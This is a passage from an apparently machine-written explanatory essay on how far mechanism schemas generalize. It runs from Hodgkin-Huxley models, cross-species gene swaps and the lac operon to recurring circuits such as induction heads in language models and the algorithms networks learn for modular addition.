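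Much of the disagreement disappears once one asks what the equations are supposed to explain. *On the role of theory and modeling in neuroscience* (Levenstein, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) argues that one must state the problem a model is meant to solve before classing it as descriptive or mechanistic. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) makes a similar point with the gas law, which explains why a balloon popped when a hairdryer heated it, but not why gases expand when heated. By the same reasoning, the squid equations explain why an axon fired when a given current reached it, but not why its sodium conductance rises with voltage.

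### The form and the numbers

The form of the equations applied to other excitable cells much better than the numbers did, as Hodgkin and Huxley had expected. CellML's *Hodgkin, Huxley, 1952* describes the form as the basis of almost all later models of ionic currents in excitable tissue. Physiologists did apply one number, the squid's fourfold excess of sodium entry, to the brain, and so overestimated the energy that spikes use there.

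So researchers carried over mainly a way of working from the squid to other neurons. In *The Hodgkin-Huxley Equations and the Concrete Model*, Bogen (2008) thinks much of the equations' importance comes from their use in applying squid results to other neurons.

An equation with adjustable rates and powers, and room for extra currents, can fit many cells, so its wide use is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it appears. The evidence is stronger when someone has measured the separate currents rather than only fitted the total.

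### What a good fit can miss

Zang, Hao and Cai (2026), in *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, tested how much a fit establishes when the right answer is known. They used the squid equations to generate 2,600 simulated recordings, some with the current controlled and some with the voltage controlled. They trained neural networks on the current and voltage alone, withholding n, m and h. In the main experiment, each network had up to six internal variables of its own and had to predict the next 20 milliseconds from the previous 15.

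After training, they fitted a decoder, a formula that estimates n, m and h from a network's internal variables and the voltage. They scored the estimates with R², which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. Under voltage clamp, the decoder estimated m, the fast variable that opens the sodium pathway, with an R² above 0.99.

By that measure the networks had recovered m. But the squid equations also specify how fast m changes, and the networks matched that rate poorly, with an R² of 0.27 for networks with three internal variables, 0.30 with five and 0.11 with six. A high score was possible, since the true variables scored at least 0.97 after a reversible transformation.

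The high score for m was less impressive than it looked, because m follows the voltage so closely that the voltage alone predicts it with an R² of 0.976. Small errors in m also become large errors in its rate of change. If the decoder's estimate of a variable is off by e, the error in that variable's rate includes a term of size e/τ, where τ is the time the variable takes to adjust. An error of 0.01 gives 0.04 per millisecond for m, whose τ is a quarter of a millisecond, but 0.002 for n, whose τ is five milliseconds. The way the decoder converts the network's own rates introduces another error, which can add to this one or cancel it, so two networks with nearly identical scores for m can differ widely in its rate.

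When Zang and colleagues applied the decoder to kinds of stimulus absent from training, its average score for n, m and h fell from 0.99 to 0.38 for networks with three internal variables. For networks with six, the score was 0.84. The three-variable networks had seemed especially convincing because three is the true number. Five runs with different training seeds had also reached almost exactly the same prediction error.

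In a separate comparison, Zang and colleagues used a method that searches for simple equations, with and without the experimenter's command as an input. Both versions recovered the gates about equally well under new stimuli, with scores near 0.74. Under voltage clamp, the version with the command scored 0.63 on the rates of its own variables, while the version without it scored −0.12, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that only the version with the command captured anything useful about how the system responds to intervention.

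These results come from simulated data and a few network designs, and the main networks predicted freely running voltage poorly. The same difficulty arises with real tissue, as when Denis Noble's heart model produced the right rhythm from the wrong current. Hodgkin and Huxley reduced this difficulty by measuring the sodium and potassium currents separately, then predicting a different kind of quantity, the speed of the impulse.

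The Poisson test for quanta could be applied to new preparations without refitting any constants, because it only checks whether its two estimates agree. This may make it more useful than the squid equations for extending a schema, since a new case can clearly fail the test. Intact rat muscle did not fit the Poisson rule, which showed physiologists a limit of the rule without overturning quantal release.

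### Swapping parts between species

Swapping a part between species tests how similar their mechanisms are more strictly than listing species with similar mechanisms, because the replacement has to work with everything around it. Two cells can both have vesicles, or both have a protein of a certain size, and still use them differently. For the yeast protein to replace NSF in a mammalian mixture, it had to bind the mammalian attachment protein, act on the right complexes and use ATP to pull them apart, so the surfaces where these molecules interact must have stayed compatible since yeast and mammals diverged.

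Researchers can also use a swap to find a counterpart that nobody has identified. In 1987 Melanie Lee and Paul Nurse took yeast with a defective gene for cell division, added a large collection of human genes, and looked for cells that could divide again. Those cells carried the human version of the defective gene.

A successful swap between species is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a failed swap is of a difference. In 2015 Aashiq Kachroo, Edward Marcotte and colleagues tried to replace 414 essential yeast genes, one at a time, with human genes that share an ancestor with them. Only 47% of the replacements worked, so about half failed even though the genes were related. Suppose that an unrelated gene would work one time in a hundred. A success is then 47 times as likely with a related gene as with an unrelated one, whereas a failure is only about twice as likely with an unrelated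 one. The one in a hundred is a guess, but success remains the stronger evidence as long as unrelated genes rarely work. The early failures with leucine were therefore weak evidence of a difference in the code.

Kachroo's group also found that sequence similarity only partly predicted which swaps would work. Genes from the same process tended to succeed or fail together. Nearly all the genes for making sterols were replaceable, for example, while most of those for starting DNA replication were not.

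### Textbook mechanisms as composites

Swaps matter even more because most textbook mechanisms combine results from many preparations. The standard account of a synapse draws on frog muscle for quanta, on squid for much of the evidence on calcium entry, and on yeast and cow brain for the fusion proteins. Nobody worked out the entire sequence in one animal, so the account already relies on extrapolation between species before anyone applies it to a new one.

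Composite accounts add to the difficulty that Steel's comparative process tracing is meant to overcome, because even a mechanism known in outline contains too many borrowed steps to check each one. Researchers instead treat a borrowed step as a partly justified hypothesis and build further experiments on it, returning to the step if those experiments fail. Swaps test the joins directly, but only one at a time. The NSF experiment linked yeast to mammals at the fusion machinery, so it could not reveal that yeast lacks the calcium trigger.

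### The operon, a schema that travelled badly

All four schemas became general, so comparing them cannot show what happens to schemas that do not. The operon is a useful contrast. In 1961 François Jacob and Jacques Monod explained how *E. coli* makes the enzymes for digesting lactose only when lactose is present. The genes for these enzymes lie side by side, and the cell copies them into one messenger RNA. A separate gene makes a repressor, which blocks the copying by binding to the operator, a stretch of DNA in front of the enzyme genes. When lactose enters the cell, a product of it binds to the repressor, which then releases the operator.

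The operon had much the same support as the four successful schemas. Jacob and Monod had found the same arrangement in two systems, the lactose genes and a virus that lies dormant in *E. coli*. With Arthur Pardee, they had also done an experiment much like a swap. Bacteria passed working lactose genes, along with the gene for the repressor, to bacteria that had neither. The recipients began making the enzyme within minutes, without lactose. After an hour or more, enough repressor had built up that they needed a signal such as lactose to make it. In 1957, quantitative work by Aaron Novick and Milton Weiner had also shown that at low doses of an inducer, each bacterium makes the enzyme either at full rate or hardly at all.

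Monod liked to say that what is true of *E. coli* is true of the elephant. He and Jacob repeated a version of this in a 1961 paper that used circuits of operons to suggest how an animal's cells might become different from one another.

Elephants and other animals turned out to regulate their genes differently from bacteria. Animal cells normally copy each gene into its own messenger RNA. They wrap their DNA around proteins, which tends to keep genes off, so most genes need activators to turn them on. The DNA that controls a gene can also be far from it. In mice and humans, one such sequence lies about a million bases from the limb-development gene it controls.

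The operon schema misled researchers studying yeast. In 1966 Howard Douglas and Donald Hawthorne modelled the control of yeast's galactose genes on the operon. They proposed that a repressor keeps a second regulatory gene switched off. In the late 1970s researchers found that yeast always makes that second gene's product, Gal4. Gal4 is an activator, and another protein masks it until galactose is present. Even in *E. coli*, Ellis Englesberg had found in the 1960s that the genes for using the sugar arabinose need an activator.

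Some animals and plants have something like operons. About 15% of the genes of the roundworm *C. elegans* lie in groups that the cell copies together, but the cell then cuts the RNA into separate messengers, and the groups do not depend on a repressor like the one in the lactose operon. In 2008 Ben Field and Anne Osbourn described a cluster of neighbouring genes in thale cress that together make a defensive compound. The plant switches them on together but copies them separately, and the cluster seems to have formed independently of a similar one in oats. Chloroplasts, the compartments where plants photosynthesize, have operons with shared messengers, inherited from bacteria.

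The repressor itself works well in mammals. In 2001 Heidi Scrable's laboratory used the bacterial repressor and operator to control a pigment gene in mice, and could change the animals' colouring by adding an inducer to their drinking water. No mouse gene is known to work this way naturally. A successful swap therefore shows that a part can work in a new setting, but showing that the new host has a counterpart doing the same job requires separate evidence. The yeast experiments on secretion provided that evidence, because the yeast gene and the mammalian protein matched and each was necessary in its own system.

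A more abstract schema did spread, in which some genes encode proteins that bind DNA and control other genes. This schema holds in bacteria, animals and plants, but it leaves out the shared messenger, the operator and the repressor, which were the operon's distinctive features.

### Which conditions seem necessary

Four successes can show only that a condition is unnecessary. A detailed equation is not necessary, because biologists established how widely the protein synthesis schema applies without one. Shared descent is not necessary for every schema either. The rate law that Leonor Michaelis and Maud Menten tested on a yeast enzyme in 1913 holds for many unrelated enzymes, because it follows from a simple sequence in which an enzyme binds a molecule, changes it and releases the product. Some reason for the similarity between cases does seem necessary, though, whether descent, chemistry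 or the averaging of many independent parts, because without one each new case would be a coincidence.

Direct tests in the new systems also seem logically necessary, because nobody can know a schema's scope without examining cases where it might fail. Jacob and Monod extended the operon to animals before anyone could test it there, while Nirenberg's group compared codons in three species before concluding that the code was nearly universal. Linking experiments are a particularly efficient kind of test, since a single success can connect two species, but they are helpful rather than necessary. Physiologists had found spikes and quanta in many animals before anyone moved a channel or a fusion protein between species.

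The operon's history also suggests that the kind of mechanism matters as much as the methods used to study it. In Wimsatt's terms, the switch of a single gene is usually less deeply entrenched than the genetic code, so lineages can alter it more easily. Schaffner describes another schema that did not spread, a 1999 model by Thomas Ferrée and Shawn Lockery of the nerve cells that steer *C. elegans* towards chemicals. The model had equations, evidence about the wiring, and measurements from a related worm, *Ascaris*. Schaffner suspects it did not spread because it describes one wiring diagram rather than a component found in many cells, such as an ion channel.

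A condition that all four successes share may still have had little to do with their success. If half of all general schemas met it, four chosen at random would all meet it one time in sixteen, and biologists and philosophers did not choose these four at random, since they are famous because they worked. To measure how much each condition helps, someone would have to list the mechanisms that biologists proposed as general in some period, including the forgotten ones, and find out how widely each one applied.

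## Which language-model circuits recur, and why they might

Interpretability researchers can look for a circuit in many language models, much as biochemists looked for the Krebs cycle in many tissues. They have found one small circuit, the induction head, in nearly every model they have examined. Larger circuits recur less reliably, and some fail to carry over even to a reworded version of the same task in the same model.

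### How an induction head works

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Most current models are transformers, which pass these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has several attention heads, which move information from earlier tokens to later ones, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which processes each token's list separately. The heads and the MLP block add their results to the lists, where later layers can use them. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's list into a score for every possible next token.

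An attention head computes a query, a key and a value at each position. It compares the query at the current position with the key at each position so far, and the better the match, the more of that position's value it copies. If s is the match score for a position, the share of attention that goes there is

e^s ÷ (the sum of e^s over all positions so far)

A score of 8 for one position and 0 for 199 others gives that position 94% of the attention.

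Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later. Two heads in different layers can then predict B:

1. In an early layer, a previous-token head attends at every position to the position just before it. At B, it adds information about A, so the list at B now records that the token before it was A.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from these lists. The key at B therefore carries the information "preceded by A".
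3. At the second A, the induction head's query matches keys that carry this information, so most of its attention goes to B.
4. The induction head copies B's identity to the current position, which raises the score of B as the next token.

If a text begins "The cat sat on the mat" and later repeats "The cat", an induction head will favour "sat" as the next word. The circuit also works on random tokens, because it does not depend on their meaning. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the link between the circuit's two heads K-composition, because the first head's output goes into the second head's key.

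The induction circuit is the nearest thing in interpretability research to a mechanism schema with many instantiations. The schema specifies two kinds of attention head, what each does and in what order, but not which layers the heads are in or how many there are. Some models may use a different arrangement. Nelson Elhage and colleagues, who described induction heads in 2021, saw signs of one in GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. There the first head seems to find the earlier occurrence of the current token and pass on its position, and the second head attends to the token after it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that induction circuits in larger models are more complex than the two-head version.

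### The universality claim

The idea that circuits recur came from work on networks that recognize images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) hypothesized that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks", a claim they called universality. A feature is something in the input that part of the network responds to, such as a curve. They wrote that if the strongest form of the hypothesis held, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features, but that if it was mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year.

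Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, carried out the first large survey of a language-model circuit. They tracked 34 transformers during training, the largest with 13 billion parameters. Earlier descriptions had been vague, so they defined an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and raise that token's score.

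In models with two or more layers, induction heads formed during a short, early stretch of training. At the same time, the models became much better at in-context learning, using the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. One-layer models did not go through this change, as expected if an induction head needs to read from an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in transformers of any size. Their evidence was strong only in small models without MLP blocks, where removing the heads removed much of the ability. In large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved.

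Later work supports the claim that induction heads are common more strongly than the claim about what they explain. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) scored heads on how closely they follow the induction attention pattern. The best head in each of eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head. Switching off the best head made the models worse at completing copied sequences. But in one of the models, Pythia-70M, switching off the MLP block in the same layer lowered the copying score by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for the head, so the two-head schema leaves out something this model relies on.

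In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt studied how 12 models learn in context from a few worked examples. They found that this learning depended mainly on a different type of head, especially in larger models. These heads encode the task that the examples illustrate, and many of them started out as induction heads during training.

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested whether models depend on their induction heads. Each of 2,000 test sequences had 256 random tokens, in which the pair A B appeared once and A appeared again at the end. In each model, three to six heads attended to B at least 50 times as much as expected by chance. In a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture, removing six heads, three of them induction heads, cut the rate of correct predictions from 16.1% to 0.85%. Removing other heads from the same layers cut it only to 10.6%. The results for three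 models with about a billion active parameters are harder to interpret, because the intact models predicted B only 1 to 5% of the time. That is far above chance, about one in 10,000, but it leaves little accuracy to lose when heads are removed.

### When heads appear and where

Finding induction heads in two models does not show how similar the two circuits are. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, proposes five ways circuits in different models may correspond, drawing on the criteria neuroscientists use to match cell types between animals.

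| Correspondence | What the two circuits share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | The job they do | Both models have heads that complete repeated sequences |
| Developmental | When they form in training | Both form after about 2 billion tokens |
| Positional | The layer, or the relative depth, they are in | Both are about halfway through the network |
| Relational | How they connect to other parts | Both read from a previous-token head |
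| Configurational | The region they occupy in the space of weights or activity | Both heads' weights lie in the same region |

Trott treats functional correspondence as the minimum and the other four kinds as additional evidence. For a mechanism, relational correspondence seems at least as important, because two circuits that do the same job with differently organized parts are two mechanisms. In the fruit fly and mouse clocks, for example, PER pairs with different proteins. Surveys that identify induction heads by their attention patterns alone therefore establish less than they appear to.

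To try out the framework, Trott studied previous-token heads in Pythia, a family of open models that come with saved copies, or checkpoints, from many points in training. The study covered nine training seeds of each of four sizes, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, at 16 checkpoints each. That makes 576 snapshots of 36 networks. Each network read ten English stories of about 1,000 words. Trott scored every head by the average share of attention it gave to the token just before the current one:

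R = (1/(n − 1)) × [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)]

Here n is the number of tokens in a sentence and A(i, j) is the attention from token i to token j.

The best head's score rose sharply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four model sizes. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation. The average correlation between curves was 0.99 for two seeds of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the score started rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak.

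The heads' positions varied much more than their timing. In the 14-million-parameter model, the strongest previous-token heads appeared in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, the strongest heads were only somewhat more likely to be in the middle layers. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their position is not.

The correlations somewhat exaggerate the agreement, since any two curves that start low and rise once will correlate strongly. The agreement on the starting point is more informative. Only four of the 16 checkpoints come after step 1,000, so the study is better at dating the heads' appearance than at tracking them afterwards. Trott measured where the heads attend but did not test whether the models use them. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) found similar timing in Pythia-14M and Pythia-410M for other heads, which seem to help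 with words that have more than one meaning.

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, compared all the heads in a network instead of one type. They trained 26 variants of GPT-2, using 50 seeds for each variant with two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each variant with 12. They recorded each head's attention on 100 prompts, found the most similar head in the same layer of every other seed, and averaged the similarities. A score of 1 means that every seed has an identical head.

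In one eight-layer variant, the average score fell from 1.0 in the first layer to about 0.70 in the fifth. This middle-layer dip was larger in deeper networks, and in later layers the less stable heads tended to matter more for the network's predictions. The scores probably overstate how stable the heads are, because the method always picks the best match, and heads that attend mostly to the first token look alike whatever else they do. The running lists of numbers that the heads read from and write to were much more similar across seeds, so different sets of heads can apparently add up to nearly the same result.

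### Larger circuits

The best-studied larger circuit handles sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues identified it in the smallest version of GPT-2. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads then steer attention away from the repeated name, and name-mover heads attend to the remaining name and copy it.

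Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the same circuit in the larger GPT-2 Medium, with small differences. They then gave the model a task that looks unrelated, in which a sentence lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the colour of the pencil. Of the 32 most important heads for either task, 25 were important for both. In the colour task, three heads that gather information from the question replaced three inhibition heads and a head that lowers the score of the wrong name.

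GPT-2 Medium answered the colour task correctly only 49.6% of the time. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When they adjusted four middle-layer heads to behave as those heads do in the names task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as the names circuit predicted. The experiment is good evidence that one network reuses a circuit for two tasks, but it shows the circuit recurring across networks only between two sizes of GPT-2.

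Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed circuits for four tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they searched for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the whole model's performance. In models of very different sizes, induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion training tokens, and name-mover heads between 2 and 8 billion.

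Individual heads gained and lost roles during training. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name-mover after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion, but the model kept solving the task. To find out whether the method had changed too, Tigges and colleagues measured how much of the effect at each step of the names circuit came from the expected kind of head. These shares stayed fairly steady through training and were generally above 50%. They were also high in the larger models, although Pythia-160M lacked one type of head that the others used. Circuit size correlated with model size, at 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. Tigges and colleagues note that all these results come from one family of models with the same design and training data.

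Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, looked beyond one family and got a mostly negative result. The study compared Pythia 1B with OLMo 1B and OLMoE, two open models trained on a different collection of web text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its blocks. Xu picked out heads by their attention patterns, replaced their output with its average, and measured the change in accuracy on the names task, in percentage points:

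| Model | Accuracy when intact | Previous-token heads removed | S-inhibition heads removed | Name-mover heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 90.4% | −82 | −33 | +7 |
| OLMo 1B | 87.8% | +6 | −32 | −17 |
| OLMoE | 58.6% | +26 | +1 | −18 |

Each model depended most on a different type of head. Xu repeated the comparison on three other tasks, and no two of the 12 combinations of task and model matched in both their main type of head and the approximate size of its effect. That is a demanding standard, and there was a weaker regularity, as OLMoE relied mainly on previous-token heads in the other three tasks.

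The Pythia row seems to conflict with Tigges and colleagues, who found name-mover heads throughout that family. Redundancy probably explains part of the conflict. Removing only the name-mover heads helped Pythia slightly, but when Xu removed the S-inhibition heads as well, accuracy fell to 37.6% and the model began to favor the wrong name. If other heads can make up for a missing group, removing one group at a time gives a poor picture of the circuit. Tigges and colleagues instead traced each group's effect along particular connections. Some of the apparent difference between models may therefore come from the methods, but redundancy does not explain why previous-token heads matter so much in Pythia and so little in OLMo.

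A circuit's scope can be narrow even within a single network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks, including seven of the names task, and found a circuit for each variant in three models. It then tested whether each circuit could do other variants of the same task. Only 43 of 136 pairs transferred in both directions. Two models may therefore share a circuit for one wording of a task but not for another.

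Evidence from very large models is scarcer. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) notes that most circuit searches use models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) describes the results from Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, as mixed, and cites a finding that circuits in larger models are denser and harder to isolate. *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models* (2026) reports 52 to 82% structural similarity between modular arithmetic circuits across three model families, but warns against calling them universal.

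### What could stand in for descent

Two networks trained from different seeds share no weights, so neither inherited its induction heads from the other. Their similarity resembles that of two unrelated lineages that arrive at the same solution because few others would work. The networks usually share a design, training data and the objective of predicting the next token. Names, phrases and formatting recur within a text, so a model that copies them makes fewer errors, and a transformer needs only two heads to copy them. Trott makes a similar argument from the objective. This explains why simple copying circuits should recur more reliably than a circuit for tracking who gave a drink to whom.

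Researchers have varied the design most. One-layer transformers do not form the usual induction circuit. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) found that induction heads emerge more slowly when the model learns from longer sequences. Bali and colleagues trained matched sets of networks with two versions of the training algorithm, one of which also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. This version made the heads of deeper networks much more alike across seeds, with almost no change in how well the networks predicted text. In 2024 Junxuan Wang and colleagues found a counterpart of the induction circuit in Mamba, which has no attention heads. The schema can therefore apply to models with different parts, but a description that covers both transformers and Mamba has to leave out attention heads.

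The influence of data is harder to isolate. Stephanie Chan and colleagues did so in 2022 by training small transformers on sequences of images. The transformers learned from context when items came in bursts, as words do in natural text, and when there were many rare items. In language models, *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traced which training examples promote induction heads in two Pythia models. Changing the data mostly affected every head in the 14-million-parameter model in the same direction. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads weakened while others strengthened, which looks like compensation. Comparing existing models is less conclusive because they usually differ in several ways at once. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, for instance, differ in training data, design details and how they split text into tokens.

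Researchers seem to have varied the training objective less than any other factor. Nearly all the models in these surveys learned by predicting the next token, so the surveys cannot show how much of the similarity depends on that objective.

Some networks descend from others. Developers often make a new model by fine-tuning an existing one, which means continuing to train it on more specialized data, so the new model starts with all the weights of the old one. Nikhil Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with several models fine-tuned from it and found that the same circuit tracked which object was in which box. The fine-tuned models were better at the task mainly because parts of that circuit worked better.

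A head's index within its layer can help distinguish descent from convergence, much as the codon table does in biology. Nothing in the design makes the third head of a layer better suited to a job than the fifth, so there is no reason to expect independently trained networks to use the same one. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter network from six seeds to recall a code word from earlier in a text, and each seed used a different set of heads. In one seed, the important heads were all in the first layer, and removing four of them cut accuracy from 84% to 15%. In others, they were in the last few layers. On a harder version of the task, accuracy reached 66% in one seed and 33% in another.

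Continued training gave the opposite result. Xu followed the 124-million-parameter network, already trained on one collection of text, as it trained on another. At the end it had the same five induction heads and no others. This was a mild test, since both collections were English web text and the second phase was only about half a billion tokens long.

Inheritance is less exact over longer training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) compared the first induction heads to form in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE with those at the end of training. The overlap, measured as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in either, was only 0.29 to 0.33. By the end, OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads had almost completely lost the induction pattern, and other heads had taken over. OLMo kept all its early heads, and its overlap was low because new ones joined. A fine-tuned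 model is therefore likely to keep its parent's circuits for a while, but after much further training a researcher needs to recheck a list of particular heads before reusing it.

Distillation, in which a new model (the student) learns to imitate the outputs of an older one (the teacher), is a weaker form of descent, because the student may inherit the teacher's behaviour without any of its weights. In 2025 Reilly Haskins and Benjamin Adams compared GPT-2 with a smaller model distilled from it and found that the student had reorganized, merged or dropped some of the teacher's components and often relied more heavily on fewer components. Separately trained models may also share an ancestor of this kind if their developers trained them on text written by the same older model.

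## Quantitative models of neural network mechanisms

The clearest equations for a neural network's mechanism come from networks far smaller than language models, trained to do addition modulo a prime number p. This means adding two whole numbers below p, dividing the sum by p, and keeping the remainder. Hours on a clock add the same way with 12 in place of p, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. There are only p² possible pairs, so researchers can check a network's answer for every pair.

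### Addition on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs for training and the rest for testing. It memorized the training pairs after about 1,400 passes through them, but did badly on the others until around pass 10,000, when it quickly learned to answer nearly all of them. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

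By the end, the network was scoring each possible answer c to the sum a + b with a formula close to this one:

score(c) = sum over k of α_k cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Each k is a frequency, the number of times the wave rises and falls as c runs from 0 to p, and α_k is the weight the network gives that wave. A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the right answer. Take a single wave with p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the remainder is 1:

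| Answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The network builds the score in four steps. Write w for 2πk/p:

1. The first layer of weights turns a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which place it on a circle, and does the same for b.
2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these to get cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and the matching sine.
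3. The output weights multiply these by cos(wc) and sin(wc) and add them, which gives cos(w(a + b − c)).
4. The network adds up the results for its different frequencies.

The network needs several frequencies because, when the modulus p is large, some wrong answers score almost as well as the right one at any single frequency. With p = 113, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency k = 14, where the right answer scores 1. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at k = 35, so its total over the two frequencies is 0.008, against 2 for the right answer. An answer that is off by 16 still totals 1.96 over these two frequencies, but adding a third, k = 52, lowers its total to 1.3, against 3 for the right answer.

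Nanda and colleagues found that their network used five of 56 possible frequencies. They fitted the five weights α_k, and the formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million scores. When they replaced the scores with the formula's values, the error on unseen pairs fell by about four fifths.

Any set of scores that depends only on a + b − c can be written as a sum of waves if one uses all the frequencies, so a good fit of this form is partly guaranteed. The fit also shows that five frequencies are enough. The stronger evidence comes from inside the network. If the network uses the identity in step 2, the two products should have equal weights, and for k = 14 Nanda and colleagues measured 44.6 and 43.6. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the error, while removing everything else lowered the error by 70%.

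### What varies between seeds

Nanda and colleagues repeated the training with four more seeds. All four networks used the same algorithm with different frequencies:

| Run | Frequencies used |
|---|---|
| Main run | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

The runs share three frequencies (31, 42 and 52), about as many as one would expect if they had drawn their frequencies at random from the 56. This makes sense because, when p is prime, changing the frequency only rearranges the same numbers around the circle, so the problem does not favor any frequency over another.

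*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the formula to other groups. A group is a set of operations in which doing one and then another always gives an operation in the set, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. Each operation can be represented by a matrix, a grid of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to doing one operation after the other. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes a candidate answer c, and adds up the diagonal. This total is largest when c is correct. For addition modulo p, the matrices are rotations and the total is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the earlier formula is a special case.

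Chughtai and colleagues tested seven groups, using two network designs with four seeds each, and concluded that every network used this algorithm. But most groups have several suitable sets of matrices, and which of them a network learned was somewhat arbitrary. Across 50 seeds on the group of rearrangements of five objects, networks most often learned two of the six non-trivial sets, usually the same two. Some learned different sets or more than two, and one set never appeared. Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, in which networks share the same principles but implement them differently. Under strong universality, similarly trained networks would have the same features and circuits.

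Even the shared principle is disputed. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues analyzed networks trained on the same kind of rearrangement problem and concluded that the networks sort the operations into cosets, which are equal-sized blocks of a group, without multiplying matrices. Chughtai and colleagues had also looked inside their networks, so the two groups disagree about how to interpret the same sort of measurements.

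### Clocks and pizzas

Changing the network's design can change more than the frequencies. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks to add modulo 59. A standard transformer used the algorithm above, which they call the clock because it adds angles. A second network, whose attention always weighted the two numbers equally, seemed to average their positions on the circle instead. All pairs with the same remainder have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the network works out which line a midpoint is on, rather like finding the slice of pizza it lies in. The score for a single frequency is then

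|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor measures how far the midpoint is from the centre. In the example with p = 7, it is 0.62, so the right answer scores 0.62 instead of 1, and the next-highest answers score 0.39. When a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and all the answers have nearly equal scores. The network compensates by using several circles, because different pairs are opposite on each one. The pizza network's accuracy was 32.8% with one circle and 91.4% with three.

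When Zhong and colleagues isolated each of the three main circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%. A researcher who had tried only the clock formula might have accepted 75% as a rough success. Networks switched sharply between the two algorithms as the strength of attention and the size of the network varied. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm at once, and a few arranged the numbers in shapes other than circles.

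*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs use versions of one mechanism. The paper reports that in all three, the input to a typical first-layer neuron is the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, both at the same frequency. It proves that such a neuron is active only when the answer lies in a certain set of numbers, which are neighbours when all the numbers are arranged around a circle according to that frequency. Neurons at other frequencies pick out other sets, and the right answer is the number that the sets have in common.

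They compare this with the Chinese remainder theorem. A whole number below 91 is fixed by its remainders on division by 7 and 13, so if these are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. The networks use looser sets than numbers that share an exact remainder, so the method works even when p is prime. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to use frequencies that divide it exactly.

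The theory also predicts how many frequencies are enough. Suppose a network draws m frequencies at random and weights them equally. The right answer will beat every rival by more than a fraction δ of the maximum score, with probability at least ρ, if

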